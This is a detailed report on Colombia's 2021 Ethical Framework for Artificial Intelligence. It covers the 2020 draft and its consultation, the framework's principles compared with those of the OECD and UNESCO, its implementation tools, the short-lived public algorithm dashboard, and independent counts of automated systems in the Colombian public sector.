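# Colombia's 2021 Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence and its implementation tools

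## What is the framework, and how was it written?

The Colombian Presidency published the *Marco Ético para la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia) in October 2021, under President Iván Duque. This guidance document sets out ethical principles for designing and using artificial intelligence (AI) systems and lists tools for putting those principles into practice. It is mainly for the public sector. Bogotá's health department recommended it in a 2023 notice, *Marco ético para la Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia*, and described it as a guide with recommendations for public entities that plan and manage AI projects.

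The framework is soft law, so the government expects public bodies to follow it but they face no legal penalty if they don't. In a study for the Colombian digital-rights organisation Fundación Karisma, Camacho Gutiérrez (2022) noted that the country then had no AI regulation in the strict sense. No decree or resolution required, allowed or prohibited anything about the use of AI. The only exception was one article of the National Development Plan, which gave priority to emerging technologies in state services.

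A discussion draft from August 2020 (the 2020 draft) has the same title as the final text, and many descriptions of the framework mix the two.

### The mandate in CONPES 3975

Colombia's National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES, from its Spanish initials) approves numbered national policy papers. CONPES 3975, of November 2019, was the National Policy for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence. A CONPES document is not a law, but Camacho Gutiérrez explains that the state measures public entities against its targets and that citizens can demand an account of the results.

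In CONPES 3975, the council called for an ethical framework covering the design, development and deployment of AI across sectors. It also asked for regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products or services, with guidance or temporary relief from a regulator), an international council of advisers, a document on data infrastructure, and guidelines for sharing data through data trusts or data commons. The framework was therefore one part of a larger programme aimed mostly at building an AI market. *Ethical Frameworks and Regulatory Governance* (Thoene, García Alonso and Dávila Benavides, 2024) lists the policy's 14 principles for AI development. The first is that Colombia should become a laboratory for creating its own AI market. The ethical framework comes seventh, together with security and human rights. The successor policy is CONPES 4144, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*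 (2025).

### The 2020 draft and the case for ethics before regulation

Armando Guío Español, a consultant affiliated with Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, wrote the draft alone. CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, commissioned it for the Presidency's advisory office on economic affairs and digital transformation. In *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, Guío Español (2020) stated that the text did not represent the official views of the government or CAF, and offered it as a first input to a national conversation. The government was still involved in the work through Víctor Manuel Muñoz, then the presidential adviser on digital transformation, who was one of the draft's three reviewers.

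One of the two reasons Guío gave for having a framework was the risk of harm. Experience abroad showed that AI in courts, policing and financial markets could lead to discriminatory and unjust practices, and its use could conflict with rights that Colombia protects in its 1991 Constitution and in treaties. He added that the pandemic might have accelerated automation at the expense of Colombian workers.

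The other reason was timing. Guío argued that ethical discussion lets a society reach some agreement on the limits it wants, and disrupts innovation less than a regulatory framework would. People can keep exploring the technology and observing its effects, and the evidence they gather can later justify regulation or some other measure. He expected the principles to form the basis for future rules, so he said the debate had regulatory implications.

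Guío repeated part of this case a year later in *The Colombian case*, a study he carried out in 2021 with Muñoz and Tamayo. They listed three advantages of a soft-law guide: it involves simpler procedures than binding rules, it can adapt to technical change, and it leaves companies and public entities less afraid of using AI because they face no sanctions. They also expected a guide to gain credibility with private firms if the state applied it to itself first.

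Camacho Gutiérrez objected that the draft's justification named no AI system running in Colombia and did not explain what shortcomings in existing legal limits an ethical framework would fix. The second objection is more serious because Colombia already had constitutional rights and a data protection statute, Law 1581 of 2012. During the consultation, a health company asked for an explicit link between the framework and that law. Another participant asked which AI problems the principles could solve and what policy actions would follow. *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* (2023), a Colombian law article, argues for a mandatory framework instead.

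Thoene and colleagues say the national strategy as a whole follows a "market-oriented state" model, in which the government interferes little, prefers soft instruments and leaves innovation mainly to private actors. Their reading fits the reasons given in the draft, but it rests on policy documents and a single interview, with Guío himself.

Guío deliberately limited the draft to the specialised systems then in use, chiefly machine learning and deep learning. He thought that general AI was not part of the available technology and that debates about living alongside conscious machines belonged more to fiction than to reality. He found such debates exhausting and thought they could distract from more pressing matters, such as how organisations process data and which models guide the design of algorithms that already affect thousands of people. He therefore built on data ethics, a field that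 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo had divided into the ethics of data, algorithms and practices. Both the draft and the final text predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

### The consultation

The government opened the draft to comment from 20 August to 7 October 2020, according to the Presidency's reply to a citizen petition, which Camacho Gutiérrez cites. LATINNO's *Ethical Framework for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of citizen participation in Latin America, reports that the presidential office posted the text on Urna de Cristal, a public transparency website, and set up a dedicated mailbox where anyone could send comments. The Presidency counted at least 273 comments from public bodies, companies, universities, civil society and individual citizens.

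Six discussion groups, which the government called technical tables, ran alongside the written process. Muñoz and colleagues report that international organisations, NGOs, company representatives, students and university leaders took part. At the private-sector table, regulators could hear where particular tools might hinder innovation. At the education table, university representatives asked for ethics in AI curricula. The final text lists the Ministry of Education, the Inter-American Development Bank, CAF, the Berkman Klein Center and a higher-education innovation laboratory among the leaders of the tables.

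Camacho Gutiérrez found short written accounts of each of these meetings in the public record, but no dates, description of the method or lists of participants. Only the Berkman Klein meeting had a detailed summary, which was available in English, and an attendance figure (more than 25 experts).

### Versions and dates

Camacho Gutiérrez cites four successive texts, which the government scattered over several official websites without a record of changes.

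| Text | Date | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft | August 2020 | Presidency |
| "Version 1" | 2021, no month given | Presidency's advisory office |
| "Version 2" | May 2021 on the cover, online 11 June 2021 | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation |
| Final text | October 2021 | Presidency |

The science ministry posted a version of the framework in June 2021 and opened its own consultation on it. Meanwhile, the closing date on the Presidency's consultation page changed to 11 June 2021, with no explanation. Camacho Gutiérrez could not tell from the final text whether two agencies had been running separate consultations on different versions.

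The best date for the framework is October 2021. Camacho Gutiérrez cites the final text under that date, and Thoene and colleagues give the same month in their table of policy documents. Other dates mostly belong to earlier versions. The Australian National University's library holds an English translation, catalogued as Consejeria Presidencial para asuntos economicos y transformacion digital's *Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (2020). If that year is right, it can only be a translation of a draft. A date in the first half of 2021 likewise points to one of the intermediate versions. LATINNO lists the consultation as running from early 2020 to August, which cannot be correct for this text because the draft itself dates from August. Thoene and colleagues contradict their own table elsewhere in the article, where they mistakenly write that the government released the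 framework in 2020.

Guío wrote the draft alone and the final text with Elena Tamayo Uribe, P. Gómez Ayerbe and M. P. Mujica. The draft carried a disclaimer about official views, whereas the Presidency published the final text in its own name. Guío had wanted one framework for both the public and private sectors, but the final text mainly addresses public entities, and in 2021 Muñoz and colleagues were still recommending that the government work towards a version for private companies. The section justifying the need for a framework appears only in the first draft, so readers have to go to the 2020 text for the argument for ethics before regulation.

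The lists of principles and tools also became shorter. The draft has ten principles and fifteen tools, while Muñoz and colleagues count nine principles and eight tools. Their figures may not match the final text, because the latest access date in their bibliography is 30 June 2021, almost four months before that text appeared.

### Two accounts of the drafting

Muñoz and colleagues present the process as "collaborative governance", in which public and private parties jointly define a goal and how to reach it. They say the government wrote a first draft based on a review of efforts around the world, different sectors of society stated their needs and concerns, and each discussion table reached conclusions that went into the framework.

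This is the main favourable study of the framework, written by people who made the framework. Guío drafted the 2020 text and co-wrote the final one with Tamayo. Muñoz reviewed the draft and ran the office for which CAF had commissioned it. Their inside knowledge of the process makes them good witnesses to what the government intended, but less useful judges of whether it worked. Their study does not trace any participant's comment to a change in the text.

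Camacho Gutiérrez described a much more passive consultation. Officials replied to the written comments in a spreadsheet that also contained the comments on a separate paper about sandboxes. They thanked people, accepted some suggestions, rejected others and defended the draft, but gave no overall analysis of its strengths and weaknesses. They also did not publish a timetable or use the single government portal for consultations. The draft circulated as a scanned image, so readers could not search it or copy passages from it. This created the most difficulty for people with disabilities.

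She also interviewed twelve people from universities, companies, civil society and one government body. All but the public officials felt that inviting written comments did not count as participation. "A spreadsheet is not dialogue", one of them said. Only one of the twelve had attended a discussion table, the one at the Berkman Klein Center, by closed invitation.

Many of the complaints were about who had written the draft and what it was based on. One commenter pointed out that a single consultant had prepared it, commissioned by an international financial institution and supervised by officials. A health organisation wanted Colombia to define its own model rather than adapt foreign principles, and a regional internet organisation asked for more use of Latin American research. Guío had anticipated part of this criticism in the draft. He wrote that starting from zero would be inefficient,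 and that the real challenge was choosing principles that met the country's needs and giving them content.

Karisma, one of the critics, had itself taken part in the AI consultations. Carolina Botero reviewed Camacho Gutiérrez's study and later made similar points in a column for the newspaper *El Espectador*, so the two texts should not count as independent findings. The Duque government collected hundreds of opinions from local actors, although the column, as the website infojustice summarises it, says the government failed to collect them. But there is no way to see whether these opinions made any difference, and Camacho Gutiérrez left matching comments to changes for future research.

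Participants had little legal leverage to ask for more. Colombian authorities have a duty to consult the public on draft regulations, and a 2017 government guide, which is soft law, explains how to plan a consultation, carry it out and respond to the results. Camacho Gutiérrez argued that soft law should meet the same standard as regulations, but acknowledged that its informal status makes the minimum requirements hard to enforce.

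Botero also complained that the government did not evaluate the impact of its AI policies, and this complaint is harder to answer. Guío had defended introducing ethics before regulation partly because the time in between would yield evidence for later rules, but that requires someone to track what happens once the principles are in use. Camacho Gutiérrez found no information on citizen participation in the later stages of implementation, monitoring and evaluation for any of the AI documents in her study, including the framework.

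## What do its principles ask for, and how do they compare with those of the OECD and UNESCO?

The framework has nine principles, according to Muñoz and colleagues: transparency and explanation, privacy, human control of an AI system's decisions, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, the priority of children's and adolescents' rights, and social benefit. The 2020 draft had ten because Guío Español counted transparency and explanation separately. The other eight have the same headings in both versions. Thoene and colleagues also list ten because they used the 2020 text. Even where the headings match, the draft's demands may have changed before October 2021.

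### One principle at three levels

In the 2020 draft, Guío Español gave each principle a short general statement, then explained what it meant for data, algorithms and practices. He reasoned that a principle such as privacy has different consequences for the data a system uses than for the model. According to Muñoz and colleagues, the final text keeps these three levels.

Non-discrimination is a good example of the method. The draft's general statement is that AI systems may not produce results that harm the well-being of a specific group or limit the rights of historically marginalised populations. They also have to work for people regardless of sex, race, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. More specific demands follow at each level:

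- Data: developers should analyse a dataset beforehand and reduce as far as possible any prejudice in its content, its classification or the way people have used it.
- Algorithms: the model should perform well for different population groups. Someone should constantly track its false positives and false negatives, and check how sex, race and the other characteristics affect them.
- Practices: a diverse group of people should take part in the design. Teams should use impact matrices to find discrimination early, and should consider ways to withdraw a discriminatory system immediately.

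Suppose a city uses a model to rank families for a housing subsidy. At the data level, staff would check whether past records missed families in informal settlements. At the algorithm level, they would compare how often the model wrongly rejects eligible families from each group. At the practices level, somebody would need the authority to switch the model off. The algorithm check matters because a model can have a low average error rate and still be wrong much more often for one group. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which a facial analysis system had an error rate of 34.7% for women of colour and a far lower rate for white men.

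Tracking errors by race or religion requires sensitive information, and the draft's privacy principle restricts its use. Designers may use the personal information they need to make a system work properly and to avoid false positives and negatives, but they may not base decision criteria on characteristics from a person's private sphere. A team could therefore use religion to audit a model's errors but not to decide anyone's case.

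The three levels are uneven. For human control, the data level contains one sentence, which requires people to set the criteria for collecting and processing data. Muñoz and colleagues admit that some of the framework's principles are not "actionable", meaning that no method for concrete action supports them. They count human control as actionable, however, because it led to the dashboard, the government's public website of state AI projects, where citizens can monitor what public bodies do. This reading is generous, because looking at a website gives citizens much less power over a system than the total human control that the draft demanded.

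### Limits on transparency and explanation

The transparency principle in the 2020 draft calls for complete information about a system's design, functioning and impact, including the sources of the training data, the criteria for classifying that data, the model's accuracy and the teams who built it. Guío Español also wanted the public to have access to developers' conduct manuals, and state bodies to prefer open-source systems.

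The draft makes an exception for business confidentiality, under which the information disclosed must not compromise the confidentiality of the business model and the innovation in a way that opens them to unauthorised use. It sets no test for when the exception applies and does not say who decides. This matters most when a public body buys a system from a company. One of the regional cases Guío warned about was PredPol, crime-prediction software that the government of Uruguay acquired and the Interior Ministry dropped within three years. The World Wide Web Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, considered the case problematic partly because of its low transparency. The vendor of a similar product could cite the exception to withhold details of its model.

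William Ulrich Astaiza argues in *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* that intellectual property should give way in court to the rights to justice, defence and equality. He would still protect the owner by keeping the program secret in the proceedings, possibly requiring a deposit or insurance from the claimant, and letting the owner sue the state if the program leaked. Elsewhere he goes further and says programs containing algorithms should be open to free inspection, which is incompatible with the draft's exception.

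Under the draft's explanation principle, information must also be understandable to developers, users and the people a system may affect. Guío Español acknowledged that this conflicts with "black box" systems, whose own developers cannot fully follow how they reach certain results. An organisation using one should explain in plain terms how such systems work, why they are called black boxes and what the implications are. It must also give clear information about the system's objectives. A person refused a benefit could then learn what the model was for and how often it made mistakes, but not necessarily why it rejected her application.

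### Human control that loosens over time

The 2020 draft sets out two stages of human control over systems with some autonomy in decision-making. In the first, known as human-in-the-loop, people have total control over decisions, and algorithms can guide a decision but cannot act automatically. In the second, which Guío Español called human-over-the-loop, systems would gain more autonomy once the technology is more mature in Colombia, but people could still intervene, especially after unwanted results. He wanted the transition to take account of the jobs people might lose, so the principle is partly about protecting workers.

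The draft does not define maturity or specify who would declare that Colombia had reached it, so a public body cannot tell from the principle when it may move to the looser arrangement.

Some limits apply at both stages. Under the security principle, only people may make decisions that put someone's life or physical integrity at risk, for example in health or national security. The non-discrimination principle has a similar rule for decisions that could limit the rights of marginalised groups. Automated conversation systems must allow a person to step in at any time, and public bodies should use them with citizens only under human control. Read strictly, that rule would require staff to supervise every government chatbot.

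### Who is responsible for harm?

The responsibility principle in Guío Español's 2020 draft contradicts itself. Its general statement makes designers, developers and deployers jointly liable for harm a system does to an individual, unless there is sufficient proof that only one of them is responsible. In civil law, joint liability normally means that the injured person can claim the whole loss from any of them, and they then settle their shares among themselves.

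At the algorithm level, however, designers are responsible for the model's results and decision criteria only until deployment. After that, whoever uses the system and makes decisions with it is responsible for the results and their impact.

At the data level, by contrast, all the entities that collect and process data for a system are responsible for its integrity and for the purposes of the processing. Responsibility can never fall on only one of them, which rules out the exception in the general statement.

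If a hospital's triage model harmed a patient because its designers left out an important symptom, the patient could claim against the designers, the developers and the hospital under the general statement. Under the algorithm passage, only the hospital would be liable, because the harm happened after deployment. Most harm to the public happens then, so the algorithm passage removes most of the protection that joint liability offers.

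The two passages are consistent if the general statement is read as a rule about what the patient can claim and the algorithm passage as a rule about how the parties later divide the cost, but the draft does not make this distinction. At the practices level, it also calls for restricting agreements that limit the responsibility established by the principle, and nobody can apply that rule without knowing which version of responsibility is meant. A supplier and a public body could each rely on a different passage when negotiating with each other.

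Published commentary does not show whether the final text resolved the conflict. Muñoz and colleagues name the responsibility principle but do not quote it. Thoene and colleagues summarise it as shared responsibility among designers, developers and implementers, but they cite the 2020 text and leave out the passage on algorithms.

Neither version could create legal liability, since both are guidance. In *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio*, Ulrich Astaiza asks Congress to legislate on liability. He thinks Colombia's existing procedures for claiming compensation, from the state or from private parties, are largely adequate, but the law lacks a definition of algorithms and AI that makes them a source of obligations. Without one, judges have to reason by analogy, which he considers a temporary solution.

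### Where the principles came from

Guío selected the principles from a map of AI principles that the Berkman Klein Center published in January 2020. For the map, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues had compared documents from governments, international organisations, NGOs and private actors, so Guío thought another survey was unnecessary.

He listed the map's predominant principles as privacy, responsibility, security, transparency and explanation, fairness and non-discrimination, human control, and the promotion of human values, together with the international human rights framework. Professional responsibility was also prominent, especially in documents from companies and multi-stakeholder groups. He also used the map to work out what different sectors wanted. Governments favoured transparency, companies wanted clear rules on responsibility because these affect their products and contracts, and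 civil society was concerned about fundamental rights and discrimination. He expected the same interests to appear in Colombia.

Seven of the draft's ten principles correspond directly to subjects on that list. Inclusion and social benefit overlap with fairness and human values, but the draft makes them separate principles. The priority of children's rights has no counterpart on the list. The draft does not make professional responsibility a principle, but its practices cover much of the same content, for example through conduct manuals and a clear division of duties within teams.

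Guío explained privacy at more length than the other principles. Colombia already had data protection rules, but he argued that privacy should also be an ethical principle because private life extends beyond personal data. The principle was also meant to survive future changes, since the technology might force legislators to rethink those rules and future algorithms might need less data. He gave no separate reason for choosing most of the other principles. The map shows which principles many organisations had already endorsed, but this is weak evidence of what Colombia needed.

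### Comparison with the OECD and UNESCO

Colombia had already adhered to the 2019 OECD AI Principles when Guío wrote the draft. Thoene and colleagues say that the ethical framework was meant to follow those principles. They also report that Colombia's 2019 digital policy included criticism of the lack of concrete action after the country signed up. The OECD principles therefore probably influenced the framework directly.

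UNESCO adopted its *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* on 23 November 2021, after Colombia published its framework in October, so similarities between the two texts do not show that Colombia borrowed from UNESCO. The Colombian team knew about the negotiations, because Muñoz and colleagues mention UNESCO's work with 193 countries, but both texts could have drawn on principles that were already common.

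*Uso responsable de la IA*, an ethics guide from the Presidencia de la República under a later government, summarises both international texts. The OECD has five values-based principles and separate recommendations for policymakers. UNESCO has four broad values, ten principles and eleven areas for policy action. The table matches the framework's nine headings with the closest OECD and UNESCO principles.

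| Framework | OECD AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explanation | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Privacy | Part of the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Right to privacy and data protection |
| Human control | No separate principle | Human oversight and determination |
| Security | Robustness, security and safety | Safety and security |
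| Responsibility | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
| Non-discrimination | Part of the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Inclusion | Part of inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Part of fairness; diversity and inclusion is also one of the four values |
| Priority of children's rights | No separate principle | No separate principle |
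| Social benefit | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Part of sustainability |
| No separate principle | Part of inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Sustainability |
| No separate principle | No separate principle | Proportionality and do no harm |
| No separate principle | Covered in the recommendations for policymakers | Awareness and literacy |
| No separate principle | Covered in the recommendations for policymakers | Adaptive governance with many stakeholders |

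Colombia's principles overlap heavily with those of the OECD and UNESCO, but principles with the same name can require different things. According to the Presidencia de la República's summary, both the OECD and UNESCO link transparency to a person's ability to challenge a system's results. None of the ten principles in Colombia's 2020 draft includes this. The closest is a right to correct mistaken personal data, which an organisation cannot refuse by citing the way its technology works.

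The gap on education is smaller than it looks in the table. Bogotá's health department, the Secretaría Distrital de Salud (2023), reports that the final text recommends AI ethics education for designers, professionals and citizens. The recommendation appears outside the list of principles.

#### What Colombia singles out

The clearest difference is in children's rights. The word "prevalence" in the Spanish heading matches Article 44 of the Constitution, under which children's rights prevail over the rights of others. In the 2020 draft, Guío Español prohibited the use of children's data except in activities related to their best interests. He also wanted children to be able to understand how algorithms are designed, especially those affecting their development. This standard is stricter than the one for adults, who might receive only a general explanation of a black-box algorithm.

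The draft defines inclusion as the active participation of historically marginalised populations in designing, developing, deploying and evaluating AI. UNESCO also asks for broad participation, but the draft adds that the state should use only systems that have met inclusion criteria. Guío wanted Colombia to lead efforts against AI assistants that present women as servants of consumers, and considered genderless systems desirable.

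The draft excludes AI systems from the public sector unless they have a clear and determinable social benefit, whereas the OECD treats well-being as a general aim. The draft's requirement is easy to meet, however, because lower costs and higher productivity count as benefits. A system that saved money but made a service worse could still meet the literal definition.

#### What it leaves out or treats thinly

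Neither the draft's ten principles nor the framework's nine include the environment. The final text recommends "sustainable" systems, but in the Secretaría Distrital de Salud's summary this refers to monitoring, reliability, security and technical soundness, with no mention of energy or emissions. Thoene and colleagues found that the 2021 user manual for the dashboard added sustainability and gender equality, with questions about carbon footprint, computing hours and hardware. According to *Use of artificial intelligence in the Colombian public sector* (2026), a note by the law firm OlarteMoure, the government's later guide includes sustainability among its six principles.

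Proportionality is also missing as a principle. UNESCO says the use of AI should not go beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim and should suit the context. The 2020 draft applies a similar idea to personal data, saying that designers should use only the data a system needs, but it includes no test of whether a public body needs an AI system at all. The social benefit principle would not provide one, because a system can be useful without being necessary.

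UNESCO's proportionality principle also rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The draft's ten principles contain no equivalent ban. Its privacy principle opposes profiling people by criteria they do not know about and have not authorised, and warns against unwanted social classifications, but this is much weaker than a ban.

Guío took a firmer position in the same document's chapter on risks. Drawing on a 2019 report by Kate Crawford and colleagues, he called for a suspension of all facial recognition in sensitive public and social settings. He wanted the communities concerned to have the power to evaluate and reject the technology. He did not include this demand in any of the ten principles.

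## How were the principles to be applied, and what came of the dashboard and the sandbox?

Guío Español thought practical tools were among the most important parts of an ethical framework, because without them the principles would have no effect on Colombian society. His 2020 draft lists fifteen tools, mostly adapted from foreign governments, regulators and researchers. He did not specify which people or offices should run them, because he expected each organisation to decide that.

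### From fifteen tools to eight

The table groups the draft's tools by purpose and shows what happened to each, based on descriptions of the framework by Muñoz and colleagues and by Bogotá's health department.

| Purpose | Kept as tools | Kept as recommendations | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking algorithms | Algorithm assessment; smart explanation; legitimacy assessment | Sustainable and reliable system design | Algorithm auditing |
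| Cleaning data | Data cleaning | None | None |
| Managing risk | Risk definition and management | None | Governance models |
| Protecting privacy | Privacy impact assessments | None | Differential privacy; "litmus test" for data use; personal data stores |
| Training and internal rules | Codes of conduct | Education and research; business ethics and human rights programmes | None |

Muñoz and colleagues count eight tools, which are the seven that survived and the algorithm register, added later. They finished their research before the final text appeared, so the government may have kept some of the five tools they leave out. The health department summarised the final text, but its summary names only education and research and reliable system design as examples of the tools.

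Auditing would be the most serious loss, because most of the remaining tools depend on an organisation examining itself. An auditor tests a working system from outside, for example with a controlled experiment that measures whether it treats men and women differently. Guío reported that academics and journalists had carried out most audits one at a time, often in breach of the audited company's terms of service. He wanted audits to be more systematic and lawful.

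Three of the four privacy tools are also missing. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from published statistics, usually by adding random noise to the results so that removing that person's record hardly changes them. Personal data stores would have let people keep their data with a third party and choose when to release it to organisations. The litmus test was a simple question for staff, such as whether they would want a relative's data used in the same way.

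The draft's instructions vary in quality. Guío intended data cleaning to reduce prejudice as well as errors, but he took its six steps from a blog post by the company Geotab. The steps are tracking errors, standardising data entry, checking accuracy, finding duplicates, adding data from outside suppliers and telling the team about the new process. None of them involves checking for prejudice, so an agency could follow all six and still train a model on records that leave out poor neighbourhoods. The advice on the last step is partly about targeting customers.

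The section on risk is more useful. It includes a matrix from Singapore that classifies decisions by how likely they are to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. Under the framework, organisations should also report a system's performance to the right level of management and make sure knowledge isn't lost when key staff leave.

The OECD's *Efforts to develop a responsible, trustworthy and human-centric approach*, a chapter on AI in Latin American governments, has a table matching fourteen of the tools to the principles. Algorithm assessment, codes of conduct, ethics research and business ethics programmes apply to every principle, while personal data stores apply to only one. The chapter says the final version was launched on 12 October 2021, but the table uses the draft's ten principles, so it isn't a reliable description of the final text.

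### Smart explanation

The smart explanation tool considerably narrows the draft's explanation principle by requiring organisations to provide an explanation only where the benefits exceed the costs. Guío took the idea from a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz, who argued that making every AI system explain every decision could reduce efficiency and favour systems whose results are easy to explain but not good enough.

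The examples given were a smart toaster and a credit model. If the toaster had to explain how it determined that the bread was ready, the engineering work and legal worries might stop a company from offering the feature. With loan approvals, people may accept a less accurate model and its economic costs to be able to check whether it discriminates.

But the framework is mainly for public bodies, and few decisions about benefits or policing are as minor as making toast. The draft does not specify who should weigh the costs and benefits of an explanation, or whether an affected person can dispute the result. The agency would pay for the explanation, but much of the benefit would go to the person it had turned down, so it would have a reason to conclude that explaining was too expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kortz admitted that there was little data on the real costs, which would make that conclusion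 hard to challenge.

They also suggested a helpful limit, which is to apply to AI the norms society already has about when people must explain their decisions. A public body that must give reasons for an official's decision would then also have to give them when an algorithm contributes to it. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez (2023), in *Transparencia algorítmica y Estado Abierto en Colombia*, warn that opaque systems can violate due process when a person under investigation cannot fully know the reasons for a state decision. Cost is therefore a poor reason for refusing to explain a public decision about an individual.

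### Testing for errors before deployment

Guío wanted a confusion matrix and an F1 score to be compulsory before anyone deployed an AI system in Colombia. A confusion matrix is a table that compares a model's answers with the correct ones, and the F1 score combines two kinds of error in a single number between 0 and 1.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 applications for a cash benefit contain false documents, and a model checks all 1,000 to flag the ones that do.

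| | False documents | Genuine documents |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 860 |

The model is right in 940 cases, so its accuracy is 94%. The matrix shows that it still misses 40 of the 120 real cases, or one in three. The F1 score takes this into account by combining precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the model flags):

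- Precision = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80
- Recall = 80 / (80 + 40) ≈ 0.67
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

Accuracy is misleading here because most applications are genuine. A model that flagged nobody would be right 88% of the time, but it would catch no false documents and its F1 score would be zero.

The F1 score has a weakness too, because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the model wrongly flagged 40 applications and missed 20, the score would rise to about 0.77, even though twice as many honest applicants would come under suspicion. The draft acknowledges that some errors are more serious than others and suggests accounting for this in the measure of performance. But it sets no minimum score, so a public body could deploy a system even after calculating a very low one. These measures also work poorly for a chatbot that writes free text, because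 its answers don't divide neatly into right and wrong.

The document was not binding, so it could not legally require the tests. It is also unclear whether the government kept them, because the health department's summary of the final text mentions neither the confusion matrix nor the F1 score.

### The dashboard

Guío's tool for algorithm assessment followed a 2018 review by New Zealand's statistics agency, which found that most government agencies there had no formal process for reviewing algorithms during development and operation. He recommended similar reports in Colombia, so that the government would always know what AI projects it had and how they applied the principles. The dashboard turned this idea into a public website. It was modelled on the algorithm registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki opened in 2020, but was meant to cover the whole country.

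The Presidency launched the dashboard in 2022, according to David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez. Muñoz and colleagues had already cited one of its entries in their 2021 study, so at least a trial version probably existed before the launch. The Inter-American Development Bank supported its design, development and implementation, according to the bank's *fAIr LAC Colombia* page. The bank and the Presidency's digital transformation office also published a 37-page manual for officials, who had to enter information about their own systems.

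Muñoz and colleagues wrote that each entry briefly described the project and its use of AI, the ethical risks and how the entity was reducing them, the steps taken to prevent discrimination, and a contact. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez found much more detail in the working version:

- the system's functions, the techniques behind it and the hardware
- its cost, funding and duration
- the target population and the main difficulties in implementing it
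- the name and email address of the person in charge
- how it complied with the framework, the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation.

They considered the entries complete enough to show how public bodies used the systems. But their list of fields does not mention error rates or audit findings, and a citizen would need at least one of these to judge whether a system worked.

One entry came from the Colombian Institute of Family Welfare (ICBF), which handles adoptions. Its psychosocial teams interview families and individuals to assess whether they are suitable to adopt, and the institute uses an AI system in that process. A mistake could keep a child from a good home or place one in a bad home, so a public record matters most for systems like this. The institute also has an internal code of the type the draft recommended, the *Guía ética para la implementación de algoritmos analíticos*.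 The guide defines bias as a systematic error in one direction or in a specific subset of the data, and states that bias can sometimes offset other errors from the data source.

#### Reputation instead of sanctions

The dashboard had no penalties for breaking the principles. Muñoz and colleagues expected publicity to make entities answerable to the public without regulation, because entities would compete for a good ethical reputation and citizens could send questions and concerns to the people in charge.

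This could work for an entity that had registered. But an agency with a badly designed system could protect its reputation more easily by staying off the website, and readers would be unable to tell that it was missing. Competition also requires a reasonable number of participants.

The dashboard only ever listed six systems, by David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez's count after more than a year of operation. Yet Presidential Directive 03 of 2021 had already instructed national executive bodies to be transparent about their AI projects.

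#### How it went offline

In early 2023, the government of President Gustavo Petro abolished the presidential office that supported work on the framework. The dashboard's data became inaccessible that May. A former official who asked to remain anonymous told David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez that the government had not renewed its licence for Power BI, the Microsoft service that displayed the data. This is one person's account, but it is plausible because the office responsible had just closed.

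The data was still inaccessible when they completed their article in November 2023, and there is no later report of its return. *Dashboard para la implementación de los Principios Éticos de IA*, a page in the OECD's international catalogue of AI policies, leaves the status and end date blank, so it doesn't show that the website works.

### What independent counts found

The national government ran two other lists, one on the open data portal with 16 AI systems and one on the technology ministry's website with six, which brought the total across all three to 28 entries. David-Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez found that some systems appeared more than once, so there were fewer than 28 different systems, and that the lists could not exchange data.

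The government's own survey showed how incomplete the dashboard was. *Sistemas automatizados de toma de decisiones en el sector público colombiano* (Gutiérrez, 2023) reported that 233 of 2,939 public entities said in 2021 that they used AI, robotic process automation (software that does repetitive office tasks) or both. About 172 of those 233 entities (74%) used AI. Even if each had only one system, the dashboard's six entries would cover less than 4% of those systems.

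Juan David Gutiérrez, the researcher behind most of these figures, teaches at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá. He and his colleagues searched more than 300 public sources and found 113 automated decision systems in 51 public bodies. The Universidad del Rosario published the database in June 2023. Automated decision systems are a broader category than AI because they include software that follows fixed rules, so the 113 can't be compared directly with the six. Gutiérrez still concluded that official records omitted some systems, and singled out those used for security and policing.

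The new database was itself far from complete. Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0*, counted 400 systems in Colombia, 355 of them in operation or on trial. They estimate that public bodies introduced an average of 55 a year between 2020 and 2022, or about 165 in total. That is more than the entire 2023 database held, so much of the later increase must have come from finding systems that already existed. About 63% of the 400, or roughly 250, used AI.

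The latest count is "more than 400" systems, from a Universidad de los Andes notice marking the first year of its public algorithms project, which launched in March 2025. The count can only include systems that leave some public trace, so the real number is probably higher.

Researchers outside government can find many systems but often learn little about them. The 2025 report found public information on funding sources for only 13% of systems, on the amount invested for 28% and on results for 23%, while 69% handled personal data. The dashboard's entries were meant to include costs and funding, which was unusual internationally. In *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados*, Gutiérrez (2026) counted 83 public algorithm repositories worldwide, 75 of them active, and found that they contained little information on costs, purchasing, audits, results or impact. Colombia therefore lost a source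 of information that outsiders would find hard to reconstruct, even though the dashboard covered very few systems.

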